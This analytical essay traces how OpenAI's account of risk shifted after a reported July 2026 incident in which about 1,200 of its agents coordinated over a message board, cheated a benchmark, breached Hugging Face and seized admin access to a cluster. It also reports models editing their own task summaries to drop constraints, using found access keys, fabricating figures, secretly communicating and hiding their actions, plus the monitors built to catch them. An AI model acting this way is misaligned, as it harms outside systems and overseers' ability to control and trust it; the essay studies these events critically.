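A message board lets all 1,200 agents use the flaw, rather than only the one lucky enough to find it. Testing a single agent would therefore make the danger seem negligible, even though the group had a 70% chance of acquiring the ability.

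The agents also took on each other's goals. One paused after recognising that it should not harm a real company's systems, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The definition of misalignment in Google DeepMind's paper depends on what "the system" knows, but here one agent recognised the problem and another gave the order. The attack does not fit the category of structural risk either, because it took days instead of building up slowly, and many of the agents broke rules individually.

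### From a cyber incident to a failure of alignment

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. This description suited OpenAI, since a powerful model that tries too hard sounds more useful than one that ignores its limits. OpenAI concluded that safety and security must keep pace with capabilities, and it mentioned alignment mainly as one of several things to strengthen. It also called for the kind of defensive tools that it sells.

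On 26 August OpenAI described the same events as misalignment and called them a "warning shot". It identified four patterns behind them: the agents cheated to earn higher rewards, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI traced some of this to its own training, which had rewarded increasingly complex cheating.

The new description fits the evidence better. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. These details make OpenAI's training and testing look bad, so the company is unlikely to have invented them.

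But OpenAI also knew that outsiders were about to publish a report on the agents' behaviour. It had asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. With that report coming, OpenAI could hardly have gone on treating the attack as only a computer security problem.

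OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in May and June, as well as 19 July, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account for those dates.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The investigator has no stake in OpenAI's reputation, so their agreement with OpenAI's own phrase makes it easier to believe that the phrase was more than public relations.

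### The July letter on pacing

The attack also strengthened the case made in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July. Amodei and senior executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the signers. The letter calls for "technical and governance tools" that would "buy time to address emerging risks", according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. The article also reports that President Trump floated further controls on AI after the attack.

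The letter is good evidence that concern was widespread among staff at several companies. It is weaker evidence that any one signatory was concerned, because signing alongside 1,200 colleagues and the chief executive of a leading company carried little risk. Jacob Coxon gave up much more when he resigned from Anthropic two months later.

The executives' signatures did not commit their companies to slow down. In the passage that Semafor quotes, the signatories ask for the means to buy time, so a company could support the request and continue at full speed until those means existed. OpenAI soon adopted the letter's vocabulary. It cited its August pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development", and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted the similar wording. In September, OpenAI promised in its *AI policy window* to advocate international approaches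 to deciding when development should slow or stop. That promise endorses the letter's aim as company policy, but it still concerns collective action.

### The promised rewrite of the framework

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version and covers training as well as release.

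OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But in its written statement, it cited the attack and Astra's abilities as the two developments that had underlined the growing risks. OpenAI may have wanted to look farsighted when speaking to reporters, though the existing framework would have required stronger safeguards for Astra even without the attack.

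OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had listed autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research categories since April 2025, so it had thought of the danger. But it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and left others unmonitored. Before July its leaders apparently considered this danger possible but not close, and what OpenAI chose to monitor is better evidence of that belief than its list of categories.

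The change in emphasis became clearer on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that such a model could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI requires safeguards against both, during development and after release. The 2025 framework already treated misalignment as one route to cyber harm, but OpenAI now gives it the same standing as misuse.

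Political pressure may explain why OpenAI published so much in August. By 10 August US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Political pressure explains OpenAI's admissions less well, because a company that only wanted to calm Congress would not have volunteered that it had failed to monitor the model. In mid-November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that the suit cites the July attack, so OpenAI's admissions may cost it money.

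### A policy for disclosing misalignment

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six new cases. Any employee can now report a case and ask the company to make it public. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI may publish a case before it finishes investigating or fixes the problem.

In the six cases, models hid what they were doing or exceeded their instructions. In two cases, models altered the summaries they use to continue long tasks, and one did so to make itself disregard its normal constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. Another model used, without permission, access keys it had found online. It still failed to find the earnings figures a user wanted, and made them up. In the last two cases, groups of agents shared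 information through channels they were not supposed to use.

The delays before these cases became public suggest why OpenAI needed a policy. The Indian Express reports that one case took place in October 2025 and another in April 2026, so the public learned of them 11 and five months later. In a third case, OpenAI found in August that an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra was giving itself instructions to ignore its developers. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, called Astra the company's most aligned model to date and did not mention the August finding. OpenAI says the version it released did not behave this way.

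Damage to OpenAI's reputation probably explains the timing of the policy, since critics had attacked the company for disclosing incidents late. It explains the content less well, because OpenAI volunteered cases that no outsider seems to have known about. Kai Chen, its new head of alignment research, also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed". This statement is more believable than a general warning about the future because it criticises OpenAI along with the rest of the industry.

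OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. It warned that the six cases it released did not show how often its models misbehave, and readers cannot tell how many it left out. Grossman's argument about silence applies only when listeners know what a speaker could have disclosed. OpenAI says it wants to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria for what to publish, which would let outsiders notice when a report is missing.

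According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants disclosures to cover more, including whether copies of a model colluded, whether an agent would have done something worse under other conditions, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. OpenAI's policy calls for an account of what happened, any harm, how the company found out and what it will do next. OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face went well beyond that and answered several of METR's questions, but the policy does not guarantee the same detail in future reports.

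### Recursive self-improvement and limits on superintelligence

From September, OpenAI wrote more about dangers larger than a break-in. A few days after the company released Astra, Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind", in which he called for "extreme caution" and said he feared nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline. In another post, OpenAI warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It wrote that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

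OpenAI had already written about human control and recursive self-improvement in June, before the attack. *Built for broad benefit* said that powerful systems must remain subject to human control, and the company's proposal for a federal law called self-improvement potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, records that the proposal also said the government body testing the models should not be able to block their release. By September OpenAI was discussing when development should stop, a much stricter remedy for the same danger than it had proposed in June.

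OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gave more attention to "monitorability", meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI now measures monitorability during training and before release. The attack probably explains the emphasis, because investigators worked out the agents' motives largely from reasoning the agents had written down.

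On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI system if they could not understand it. This was a change from 2023, when OpenAI presented alignment as the problem to solve before building superintelligence.

This is the largest change in what OpenAI says about danger. The attack on Hugging Face does not readily explain it, because the agents involved were misaligned, and the attack is therefore little evidence about a system that does what its developers want. The new claim may instead reflect AI's growing role in AI research, which Pachocki thought could produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

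To set the limits, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower scores mean better predictions.

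Perplexity would have been little help in July because it is a property of the model. It is the same whether a company runs one copy or 1,200, and whether or not the copies can talk to each other. Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI published because they come from its internal code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) attributes these points to TechCrunch.

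International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that when Pachocki first proposed common limits, on 22 November, he did not specify what milestone would allow companies to cross the first one, or who would check. The statement of 30 November says the criteria for crossing the first limit should focus on monitorability, but does not settle how the limits would be enforced. It also says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. But OpenAI has not stated a level at which it would stop even if other companies continued, so nobody can show that it has broken that promise.

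Commercial interest could explain the proposal just as well as fear. OpenAI had paused its work twice and held back a model, while Anthropic had just completed a record share sale. Limits on every developer would protect OpenAI from losing more ground, and the company itself argues that shared standards keep careful developers from falling behind. OpenAI also published the statement a few hours after Amodei presented his own legislative proposals, so it may not have wanted to leave the subject to a competitor.

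### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and applied to models it intended to release. It covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

The Preparedness Framework required part of this slowdown, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. OpenAI could have weakened the framework first, as Anthropic had done in February with its promise to pause, but it didn't. That is fairly good evidence that its leaders took the danger seriously. But they also had a business reason to stop, because the agents had caused an outage and taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

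OpenAI's second pause followed a smaller event. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October without any internet connection. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has not published a figure. Another escape after July could have badly damaged its reputation, so fear of bad publicity may have contributed. Still, 11 days is a long pause for an incident of this size, and OpenAI's own monitor had found it.

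Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it monitors. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If, hypothetically, the monitored activity used 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add six units, not 20. OpenAI's estimate is therefore not comparable with the 20% it promised the Superalignment team.

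OpenAI's new monitoring seems to work better than its earlier monitoring. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. OpenAI already knew what to look for in that test. The September escape is a fairer test because it was new, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

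Since November, OpenAI has also required an approved safety case for every research task that involves agents, and a central service called Control Room can stop a task within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that if the service fails, the models stop too. Researchers will lose working time whenever that happens, and customers gain nothing directly, so these controls are better evidence of concern than another essay would be. But they also protect OpenAI from its own agents, and after July even an executive with no fear of a global catastrophe would want that.

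In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to exceed its permissions. This was the companies' most public sacrifice and the hardest to interpret. Customers would dislike both faults, so OpenAI could have had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel the release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users.

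If Altman is right, a company with no concern about catastrophe might have cancelled the release too. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. It later released other models in the GPT-6.1 series. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

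thezvi gives OpenAI credit for being loud about the cancellation. A company that worried only about quality could have delayed the model and blamed the schedule. By giving deception as a reason, OpenAI told customers something unflattering about its products, although it also showed politicians that it could restrain itself without a new law.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic announced similar measures in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both steps respond directly to its own breaches, which happened during evaluations, so they are better evidence of its wish to prevent another breach than of its beliefs about extinction.

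Anthropic later decided to postpone training its next model by six weeks. It said it made that decision independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's summary of the TechCrunch report. If so, the delay is evidence of a more general concern. But Anthropic had breached three organisations and was selling shares while it planned its next model, so it also had a reason to present the delay as unrelated to the incidents.

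Google DeepMind is harder to compare. It added its threshold for stealth and situational awareness in April, before any of these disclosures, so that change cannot have been a response to bad publicity. Since then Google has acted mainly alongside its competitors. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Joining would put each company at little disadvantage to its competitors and might protect all three from stricter rules, so membership is weaker evidence of Google's beliefs than an early report of its May incident would have been.

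### The five questions before and after the attack

The table covers one danger, AI agents that act outside their instructions, in OpenAI's documents and conduct.

| | Before July 2026 | By the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Named?** | Yes, through autonomy and the undermining of safeguards | Yes, with unauthorised communication and shared goals among agents |
| **Ranked?** | Below the tracked dangers | Beside malicious use at the Critical cyber level |
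| **Capability threshold?** | None of its own | None of its own, but a proposal for limits across the industry |
| **Resources?** | Monitoring of the work OpenAI considered riskiest | Monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations |
| **Sacrifice?** | No pause in development | Two pauses and a cancelled release |

OpenAI has changed its spending and conduct more than its formal commitments. Its *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among the safety publications from 7 October to 9 November, although the company had promised one in August. In its 30 November statement, OpenAI called for industry-wide thresholds instead of setting one for itself. Its April 2025 framework therefore still seems to apply.

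Revising the framework takes time, and OpenAI may not want to publish rules that it will soon have to change again. California's transparency law gives the company another reason to wait, especially now that the state is suing it. Until OpenAI publishes the new version, it can relax its monitoring or its safety cases without breaking a published threshold.
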